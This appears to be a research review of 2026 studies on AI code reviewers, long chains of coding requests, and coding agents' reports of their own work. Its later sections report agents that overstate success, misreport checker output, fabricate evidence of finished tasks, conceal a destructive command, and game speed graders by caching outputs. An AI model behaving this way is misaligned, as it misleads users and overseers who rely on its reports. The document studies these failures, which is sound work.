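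More review raised scores further on Terminal-Bench. The models scored 62.7% when one claim-guided critic reviewed the changes once, at $0.47 per run. They scored 65.8% at $0.62 when four critics reviewed the same version, and 66.1% at $0.77 when one critic reviewed the changes in up to four successive rounds. Using four critics cost less than using successive rounds because the agent received all the findings together and revised once. The benefit of more review varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

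These results come from only 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how often models had solved them, to leave room for both gains and losses, so the gains may differ in size on the full benchmarks. Each model had three attempts at each task, so one extra success moves its score by about a percentage point, and small differences between designs could be chance. The same critic model reviewed all seven agents, so the results don't show how much the choice of critic matters.

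### Fixes and breaks when the reviewer can only read

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many wrong programs a reviewer fixed and, separately, how many correct ones it broke. An average gain combines the two, so it doesn't show how much correct work was spoiled. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything, and it had to return a complete final program, which could be the draft unchanged.

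| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Fixed | Broken | Added cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | $0.16 |

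GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its wrong programs when it reviewed its own code, which shows that a model can improve its code by rereading it. Claude's review of its own work had no net effect, perhaps because Claude had already checked more while writing. It averaged 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

Some of the fixes had nothing to do with programming. In one case, GPT-5.5's draft failed only because it contained formatting marks that the grader couldn't read, and Claude removed them. Xiang and colleagues inspected examples but didn't count such fixes, so the fix rates may overstate how well the reviewers found mistakes in the code itself. A harness could remove such marks without a second model.

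GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts did the most damage. Its fix rate was 30% and its break rate was 12%, but at that fix rate, review would have helped only if the break rate had been below about 3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for computing medians with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite a program when it is unsure, whereas Claude tends to repair one part of it, but they didn't measure how often either happened.

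The damage may also have occurred because GPT-5.5 was reviewing solutions to problems it had failed by itself. Claude solved at least 23 such problems, and if GPT-5.5 rewrote one of those solutions, the new version was likely to be wrong. The reviewer's break rate therefore depends on which problems the writer solved as well as on how the reviewer behaves.

A user with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the program without a review. That cost $0.23 per problem and gave 91.4% accuracy, while having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft cost $0.44 and gave 89.7%.

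Fix rates can be much lower on real projects. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 made a second pass over patches for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, following written procedures for checking assumptions and tracing what the code does. It fixed 8 of the 93 failing patches (about 9%) and broke 2 of the 407 passing ones (about 0.5%). In a smaller test on 44 tasks, 33 patches passed without review, 33 after a guided review and 32 after an ordinary one. The guided review took 828 seconds on average.

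### Adding reviewers of the same model

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested whether a second reviewer would catch mistakes that the first missed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 77% of the problems with no review, 77% after criticising its own draft, 77% with one separate reviewer and 75% with two. Since the reviewers were the same model as the writer, they probably overlooked many of the same mistakes.

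More elaborate arrangements did better. In one, called MARS, three reviewers worked separately and a fourth model combined their verdicts, which raised accuracy to 82%. Qiu and Gill's own method reached 87% with a reviewer and a critic, which checks the review for false alarms and missed bugs. The two exchange messages for up to five rounds before the writer revises the program, and the process can then repeat.

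At 87%, the model solved about ten more problems than it did without review. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so a different or stronger reviewer can't explain the gain. But the method used many more model calls than a single review, and Qiu and Gill didn't test whether using those calls for fresh attempts would have worked as well.

Discussion between reviewers can also suppress a correct finding. Qiu and Gill had the models review 100 real code changes and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. Their method did worse than a single reviewer, scoring 0.457 against 0.495 on a scale where 1 is best. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus. They then changed the prompts to require the critic to say whether it had evidence for an objection and the reviewer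 to answer with code. The score rose to 0.533, but they developed and tested this change on the same benchmark.

The method raised Claude's accuracy from 71.6% to 75.2% on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where Claude could use its normal tools, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also broke some patches. One task was to add an option to a program that writes tables. Without review, the agent did this correctly in a 24-line patch. In the run with review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a different function, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent added code for that case, removed a setting that the program needed, and failed the hidden tests.

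### Reviews by a model from another company

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) measured how often an AI reviewer from another company finds something important. Xu develops the software they used, which can have Claude review an answer from OpenAI's Codex, or the reverse. The 20 tasks involved reading and analysing a real codebase, for example to locate a bug. The review arrived after the agent had answered and couldn't change the answer.

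In 8 of the 20 cases, the reviewer reported at least one problem that mattered. With so few cases, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Codex found important problems in 6 of Claude's 10 answers, and Claude found them in 2 of Codex's 10. This seems to contradict Xiang and colleagues, who found Claude to be the more useful reviewer, but the two reviewers were given different tasks, and Xu and Chen didn't randomise the task order. A Claude model also judged which findings mattered, and nobody measured whether the findings improved any code.

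In the pilot's most useful result, Xu and Chen found that their harness had been counting some failed reviews as complete. A reviewer could receive as little as 1% of the text, reply that it saw no problems, and count as having reviewed the whole answer. The harness also accepted verdicts from reviewers that had crashed or that it had cancelled. A harness that uses a critic to decide whether to accept work therefore has to check that the critic received all of the work and finished the review, because otherwise it can count a technical failure as approval.

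### What a fresh context adds

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a different model, using a stronger model, or letting the reviewer run code when agents review real programming work. The evidence on the effects of fresh context and extra computation is somewhat better.

Khullar and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of fresh context. They found that a model can rate its own patches more accurately in a new session, but the model only gave ratings and didn't identify problems to fix.

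Zhang and colleagues didn't test a critic that was the same model as the agent, so their results don't separate the effect of a fresh context from that of a different model. They also varied how much of the agent's session the critic could read. On Terminal-Bench, critics that read the whole session added about 2.5 points more than those that saw only the changes. On SWE-bench, reading the session raised the score by 1.0 point with the claim-guided critic and lowered it by 2.7 points with the task-first critic. Hiding the agent's reasoning therefore doesn't reliably improve a critic. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found may depend on the reasoning appearing as the reviewer's own, which never happens with a separate critic.

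To isolate the effect of fresh context in working agents, researchers would need to have the same model review the code in both the original session and a new one, with the same files, tools and instructions.

### A different model or a stronger one

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models from other companies review the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 used in the earlier fresh-session experiment. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 32.3%, a fresh session of Claude 28.6% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.0%. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini differed significantly from Claude, so coming from a different company didn't by itself make a reviewer better.

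In the first run, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But GPT-5.4 was also the newer model and found more errors than Claude by itself. On the pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Song concludes that the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original output, so nobody can fully verify the comparison.

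A larger study of exam questions and puzzles gives better evidence that relatedness matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models judge answers written by themselves, by models of the same family and by models of other families. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if the writer kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The improvement was smallest when a model judged itself, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

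Shared blind spots between related models could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how easy the mistakes are to see. A strong model's own mistakes tend to be subtle, while the answers it judges from other families include those of much weaker models, whose mistakes are more obvious. A cleaner test would give the same answers to two equally capable judges, one related to the model that wrote them and one unrelated. Lu and colleagues also used no programming tasks.

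A reviewer can be useful even when it is weaker than the model it reviews. Zhang and colleagues used a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as their critic, and it improved the average results of the models it reviewed, though many were more capable. Xiang and colleagues found that the weaker writer did harm when it reviewed the stronger one's work, but their reviewer had to return a finished program without running anything. Zhang and colleagues' critic could run code and only reported what it found, so the agent could test a finding before acting on it. These differences may explain why one weaker reviewer helped and the other did harm, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

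### Being able to run the code

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the reviewers the same and changed the evidence they received. Six models judged 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve SWE-bench tasks; 90 of the attempts were wrong. The models first received an unchecked, organised summary of the changes and possible omissions, and then the results of the benchmark's official tests.

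The small model Llama-3.1-8B rejected 70% of the wrong attempts but also 75% of the right ones when it had the unchecked summary. When it had the test results instead, it rejected 98% of the wrong attempts and none of the right ones. GPT-4.1 judged all 122 attempts correctly once it had the test results. Five of the six models improved on both measures, and model size didn't predict how well a model reviewed.

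This is an upper limit, because the same official tests determined which attempts were right. The reviewer only had to read the test result, which a script could have done more reliably. On a separate set of correct patches, small models sometimes wrote that the official tests had failed while citing evidence that they had passed.

Guo and colleagues also tested evidence that a real harness could produce. A model wrote a test from the task description and the patch, and the harness kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Patches that still failed the test were wrong 82% of the time, and patches that passed it were right only 30% of the time. Since 74% of these patches were wrong and 26% were right overall, neither result added much information. The full procedure, which sent undecided cases to Llama-3.1-8B, caught 76% of the wrong attempts but rejected 66% of the right ones.

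A reviewer that can run code may not run it, or may run the wrong thing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of patches that looked right but failed the official tests. The reviewers could read and run the code, yet they accepted 45 to 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and effort setting. They rejected 6 to 20% of the correct ones. At those rates, an acceptance could at most about double the odds that a patch was right. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 ran no test in 23 of 90 reviews. Some of the accepted patches may have been reasonable solutions that failed because the official tests required more than the task description did.

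None of these results isolates the effect of letting the reviewer run code. Guo and colleagues gave the reviewer test results instead of letting it run the tests itself, and they describe their one comparison with a tool-using reviewer as too limited for general conclusions. In the effort study, every reviewer could run code. A direct test would give the same reviewer the same patches with and without a working sandbox, then count how many it fixes and how many it breaks.

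### Extra computation

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that critics do more than add computing. The gates that rejected an agent's work also made the agent do more work, and they used more computing than the critics did. On Terminal-Bench, the gates improved results less than the critics did, so extra computing alone can't explain the critics' advantage there. On SWE-bench, the best gate matched the best critic, so extra work by the agent may be enough to explain the critics' gains.

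*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* found that making the reviewer think longer by raising its effort setting helped Claude Opus 5.5 only up to the medium level, while the smaller models continued to benefit above it.

None of these experiments compares an agent that has a critic with an agent that spends the same budget solving the task several times and picks one result by a vote or a test. Some early claims about self-correction did not hold up when tested this way. Until someone runs that comparison, it remains unclear whether a second model is more useful as a reviewer or as a second author.

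## Benchmarks of long task chains with and without an outside verdict

Users rarely stop after one request. In the log example, the user might next ask for a chart of logins per day, which the agent would build from the dates its faulty pattern extracts. The chart would omit every login whose line puts the date first, and nothing in the new request would prompt the agent to look for the cause. Three benchmarks from late 2026 measure how well agents perform when they build on their own unchecked work, and one also measures how much it helps to tell the agent that something is wrong.

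### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers once made. A language model wrote each description from the tests the developers had added with the change, and those tests became the hidden tests.

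The agent receives one request at a time, edits and runs the code, and submits when it believes the work is done. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. Each new request starts in a fresh context with the code as the agent left it, so a mistake remains unless the agent finds it. A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after the twentieth request. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

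On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, completing 39.2%. Within the chains, the models completed 66 to 84% of requests. This range understates the quality of their new work, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request still fails, and only 8.6% of requests added a new failure.

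Much of the fall from 95% to 51% occurs because the chance of at least one failure grows over 20 requests. An agent that got each request right 95% of the time, regardless of what came before, would get all 20 right in 36% of chains. The models got through a chain without a failure in just under 40% of attempts, and in the other chains they completed, they later repaired what they had broken. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show that one mistake leads to the next.

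### Whose code it is, and whether anyone has checked it

An agent might struggle late in a chain because its own code is hard to build on, or because that code contains undetected mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta used two comparisons to distinguish between these explanations.

The first comparison tested whether it matters who wrote the existing code. Agents attempted the same request on two versions of the code, both of which had passed every hidden test up to that point. Developers had written one version, and the agent had written the other, retrying where necessary to pass the tests. Across eleven models, results on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than on the developers' code, and averaged 1 point worse. The comparison leaves out chains in which the agent couldn't get its earlier work to pass, so it may understate how awkward agents' code is to work with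 on the hardest projects.

The second comparison tested the effect of a miss, meaning a request that the agent submitted as complete but that failed its hidden tests. After a miss, five models simply continued to the next request. On average, they failed that request's own tests 18 percentage points more often than they did after a request that had passed. This gap could also arise if hard requests tend to follow other hard ones. To check, the researchers had three of the models attempt the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code.

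| Share of next requests that failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The same requests as in the row above, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

For Kimi K3, the broken code accounts for the whole increase. For Fable 5, about half of the increase comes from harder requests, and the remaining 8.7 points could be chance. An undetected mistake seems to make the next request more likely to fail, but by less than in the simple comparison. The gap remained even when the next request didn't touch the code from the request with the mistake, so building directly on the mistake may not be the only cause. These subsets were small and the estimates are rough.

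Mistakes also pile up because agents seldom go back to them. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again.

### What the agents checked before they stopped

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this barely helped to identify the wrong ones. When the agent's own test run had passed, 8.3% of requests failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all requests.

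In one chain, GPT-5.6 broke a feature it had added earlier, and the tests it ran did not catch the mistake. It was working on cleo, a Python toolkit for command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three labels that a programmer can attach to a function, each of which turns the function into a command. Request 9 was to let programmers attach all three to the same function. The agent, now in a fresh context, looked through the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the labels were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. In its redesign, only one of the three labels created a command. All 41 tests it ran on that part of the program passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 now failed, and they kept failing for the rest of the chain.

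In 44% of chains with a failure, the first failure broke something that had worked before, usually something the agent had built for an earlier request. Losing the conversation probably contributes to this, but it can't fully explain undetected mistakes, because agents also miss them when they keep the conversation.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on building 73 software features, each in 2 to 10 stages within a single session. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where it did notice, so the main difficulty was finding the error. Three models classified the stages by majority vote, and a human reviewer who hadn't seen their labels agreed with them in 56 of 60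 sampled cases.

The agents' own tests were again poor predictors of whether their code was correct. Of the stages that ended with a passing test run, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of those that ended with a failing run. When the last run failed, the agent usually dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or older than it (321 of 367 stages). It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but did so in only 23 of those 321 stages.

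Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks covered every requirement, and 42.1% when they covered only some. To find out why full coverage didn't help more, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which checks covering every requirement had passed but the hidden tests had failed. In 34 of them, the agent got a behaviour wrong that its description had stated. In the other 26, it could have worked out the correct behaviour from the descriptions or the starting code. The agents may have written tests that checked for the wrong results, as can happen when tests are written after faulty code.

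*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used much larger requests, each with a time limit of two to four hours. In one of the 69 tasks, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then upgrades it through four later versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of its runs.

In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway. Time was rarely the reason, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Agents also reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed, so such a report multiplies the odds that the work is right by only about 1.4. Some models' reports were more useful. Opus 5.5's steps failed 26% of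 the time when it made such a report, compared with 43% overall. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute many failures to agents checking their work only against their own expectations. While building an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its working folder gave the correct order. Agents that passed the same steps were more likely to have compared their work with something they hadn't written. In one task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade to a software library, which changed how the program handled two web requests. The agent that passed compared its version with the original program, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

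### One message from outside

To measure the value of an outside verdict, Cuadron and Gupta reran the 280 chains with one change. Whenever hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent received that request's description again in a fresh context, along with a message that external verification had failed and that the code didn't meet the description. The agent then had one round to repair the work before the next request.

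Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The table gives five of the ten models, with one attempt per chain.

| Model | Chains completed, no verdict | Chains completed, with verdict | Chains in which working code broke, no verdict | Chains in which working code broke, with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
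| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |

GLM-5.3 gained the most, but some of that is probably luck, because the attempt without a verdict shown in the table scored below the model's 51.2% average over eight such attempts. The gains for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model were small enough that they could be due to chance. For all ten models, the share of chains in which the model broke working code was 3 to 9 points higher with verdicts. An agent that starts a repair without the original conversation has to work out again how the code should behave, and may damage other parts of it.

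The message contains no information about what is wrong, and most misses remained unrepaired after it. In a version of the experiment where agents kept their conversation, five models repaired 29 to 45% of their misses in one round. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time, compared with 23 to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The agents probably repaired the easier misses, so the repair itself may not account for the whole difference.

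Naming the failing tests helped much more than the bare message did. In a fresh context, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round when the message named the tests, and 16.8% when it didn't. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37.1% and 12.6%. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds brought the two models to only 28.8% and 14.4%. A test's name can be quite informative. For example, one of the tests that GPT-5.6 broke in cleo, `test_argument_decorator`, is named after one of the labels (decorators, in Python) that the model had redesigned. Even with the names, more than half of the misses remained, and the agents broke working code in about 12% of these repair rounds, compared with 5 to 7% of rounds with the bare message.

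An outside verdict can also be wrong. On 100 chains, Cuadron and Gupta rejected all the faulty submissions and a random selection of correct ones. The agents kept their conversation history in this test.

| Verdicts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% |
| No false alarms | 64% | 60% |
| One correct submission in ten rejected | 64% | 58% |
| One in two rejected | 53% | 47% |

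Individual false alarms did little damage, as the agent's work still passed after about 98% of them. They did more when agents had to respond in a fresh context, breaking working code 3.5 to 11.4% of the time at the lower rate. At the higher rate, Opus 5.5 lost its whole gain. Fresh context may therefore hinder repair even where it helps a reviewer.

All these verdicts came from the same hidden tests that determined the score, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect from a verdict based on incomplete evidence. A user who tries each feature before requesting the next could supply some of the same information, and could describe what went wrong instead of only rejecting the work.

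### Replacing the hidden tests with a reviewer

If a second model could recognise a wrong implementation, a harness could send the message without hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models could do this, using 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains, 109 by each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh contexts, without being told which model had written them.

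None of the reviewers was reliable. Seven lenient ones (the Claude, GLM and Kimi models) accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. Three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct implementations and still accepted 40 to 55% of the wrong ones. The strict reviewers were much more lenient with their own work, accepting 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations compared with 37 to 52% of other models'. They weren't told who wrote the code, so they may have misread the request the same way they had when writing it.

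Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting about 23% of wrong implementations and 8% of correct ones. At the chains' average failure rate, about 86 of every 1,000 implementations would be wrong. The model would catch 20 of those and raise about 71 false alarms. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because the correct implementations in the experiment were for requests that the same model had failed at least once, and those are probably harder to judge.

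These results seem to conflict with the critic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a cheap critic raised average scores by 4 to 10 points. The ability to run code doesn't explain the difference, because the reviewers in BOBA-Bench could write and run tests too, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time per review. They produced working tests in 94 to 98% of reviews, but only 2 to 13% of these test suites failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one.

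The critics had more failures to work on, which explains part of the difference. The agents in the critic experiments failed 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 29% of the SWE-bench tasks before review. At best, the critics repaired a net 21 to 23% of those failures, close to the share of wrong implementations that Opus 5.5 rejected. With 9% of requests wrong, the same reviewer would find far fewer mistakes and risk breaking far more correct work.

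The mistakes in BOBA-Bench may also have been harder to find. Nearly all the wrong implementations came from agents that had already run tests, so most of the remaining mistakes were ones those tests had missed. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied did little checking as they worked, which may have left more obvious faults for the critic. Some implementations in BOBA-Bench were wrong only because they broke an earlier request, and a reviewer concentrating on the current request has little reason to test for that.

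Another difference is that the reviewers in BOBA-Bench had to accept or reject the work, whereas the critics only reported faults for the agent to check and repair. A critic can be useful even if it finds fewer than half of the faults, but a reviewer that decides when work is finished has to catch most of them without rejecting much correct work, which none of the ten reviewers could do.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them against each other. Researchers could do so by giving the misses from BOBA-Bench to a critic like the one Zhang and colleagues used, letting the original agents respond to its findings, and counting what they fix and break.

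### What hidden tests cannot measure

Hidden tests in these benchmarks determine which work counts as wrong and how well reviewers score, so faults in the tests affect every result above. The agents probably also broke behaviour that no test covers, and some of the tests may have been too strict. Cuadron and Gupta had models examine 4,787 failed requests, and the models attributed 795 of them (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it. No person checked those labels, and another model or attempt had passed most of the 4,787 requests. But if the labels are roughly right, lenient reviewers may have been right to accept some of the code that failed the tests.

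An agent may also be able to fool a test it can't see. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while building them. In one attack, an encryption function stored its earlier outputs and returned them when an input was repeated, which made it appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. The researchers now change the inputs slightly for each speed measurement.

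Even sound tests cover only part of what a user cares about. BOBA-Bench doesn't measure whether the code is readable or ready for real use, and its projects are mostly small, with a median of about 400 lines of code at the start of the first chain. Its descriptions are also unusually complete, because a model wrote them to cover what the tests check, whereas real users often leave things out. Even so, the description of request 9 in the cleo chain didn't mention functions with only one label. The hidden tests required the agent to keep the old behaviour because the developers had kept it, but another user might have been happy to drop it, and the agent could have found out only by asking.

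## Records of agents' sessions compared with what the agents reported

Tasks outside benchmarks usually have no hidden tests, and a user who has left an agent to work alone often decides whether to accept the result by reading the agent's final message. Researchers have compared these messages with the agents' trajectories, and on benchmark tasks they can also compare them with the outcome.

### Claims that the record doesn't support

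Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. They call a report unfaithful if any of its claims about what the agent did or achieved conflicts with the session record or goes beyond it. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful.

In one session, the user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them, but nothing in the record showed that the code worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the code only after this, and found that it was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

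To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports about work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the record, and another checked the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They didn't count claims they couldn't settle from the record, so the true share in this sample may be higher. The sessions come from early adopters who publish them and include no private company code.

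In a separate set of cases, an agent admitted that a claim was inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged it. The researchers classified 339 such claims by kind, some under more than one heading.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent kept only the line of a code checker's output showing that the check had run, and reported "All clean" |
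| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, though no test had isolated that component |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the older version |

These shares cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Overstated success probably ranks so high partly because people notice broken software more readily than a wrong count or a doubtful explanation.

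### What users notice and correct

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the user's own reading and testing. Part of the effort went into finishing the work. In the case of the wrong repository, for example, the agent first pushed to another branch name, saw that nothing had changed, and eventually found the contributor's own copy of the project.

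In sessions where the agent's report was inaccurate, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The software was often still broken, so the difference can't be due only to the inaccurate reports.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a much larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

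Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message contained an error showing that the program had tried to use a database column that didn't exist.

That percentage is roughly 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, even though they read only one report per session. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that users fail to comment on many inaccurate reports.

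The logs rarely show how an episode ended. In 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes where they do, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so errors that the agent had already found and fixed are mostly missing. The 2.99% therefore doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

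Benchmark records, which don't depend on complaints, give a more favorable picture of agents' ability to recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful agents responded to at least one visible sign of trouble in 92% of cases, but failing agents did so in only 37% of cases before their runs became unrecoverable.

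Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the evidence for this trend is weak. When they analysed code editors and command-line agents separately, neither increase was statistically significant. Inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of command-line episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so the shift towards them could explain some of the rise. The number of episodes per user message was also falling. The share may therefore have risen because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster, without inaccurate reports becoming more frequent.

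### Failed runs that agents reported as successes

A benchmark's grader identifies every failed run, whether or not anyone complained. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted how often agents claimed success in failed runs. In one set of tasks, tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers, and an agent might say it has processed a refund when the database contains none. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48% of failed runs on the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records.

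On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the service, the share was only 3%. This may be because a customer who can see that the phone still has no connection is unlikely to let the conversation end with a claim that it works. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks were the only group where the customer could check, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

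In a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were old, GPT-4o among them, and Advani left out two agent designs that entered "success" every time they finished, so the figure is weak evidence about current coding agents. But it does show that polite phrasing in conversations with customers doesn't explain all false reports of success.

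Zhao and colleagues found a more serious kind of false report in their command-line runs of seven models from 2025. In 26% of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent faked evidence to support a claim that it had produced results or finished the task. A Claude model drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

The researchers also marked when each run went wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Its decisive error came at step 7, and by about step 12 it could no longer recover. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder, took the lack of output as success, and built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake became apparent 21 steps later, when a command returned the message that the folder was not a repository.

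Agents began 84% of the fabrication at or after the point of no recovery, the step after which they never got back on course. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure leads agents to fabricate, not the reverse. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they identified the point of no recovery in hindsight. An agent that stops working on a solvable problem and invents a result would produce the same pattern.

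Newer agents seem to do better on short tasks. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories in which a shortcut would look like finished work. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with their command logs. In five of 18 runs, Gemini CLI claimed success it hadn't tested, concealed a destructive command or said almost nothing about its edits. Claude Code did one of these things in two runs, and most combinations never did.

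However, twelve runs are too few to rule out a substantial problem. An agent that misreports one run in five on average would still have about a 7% chance of reporting all twelve correctly. The tasks were also small, and false completion reports remained common on the much longer tasks of Multi-step SWE.

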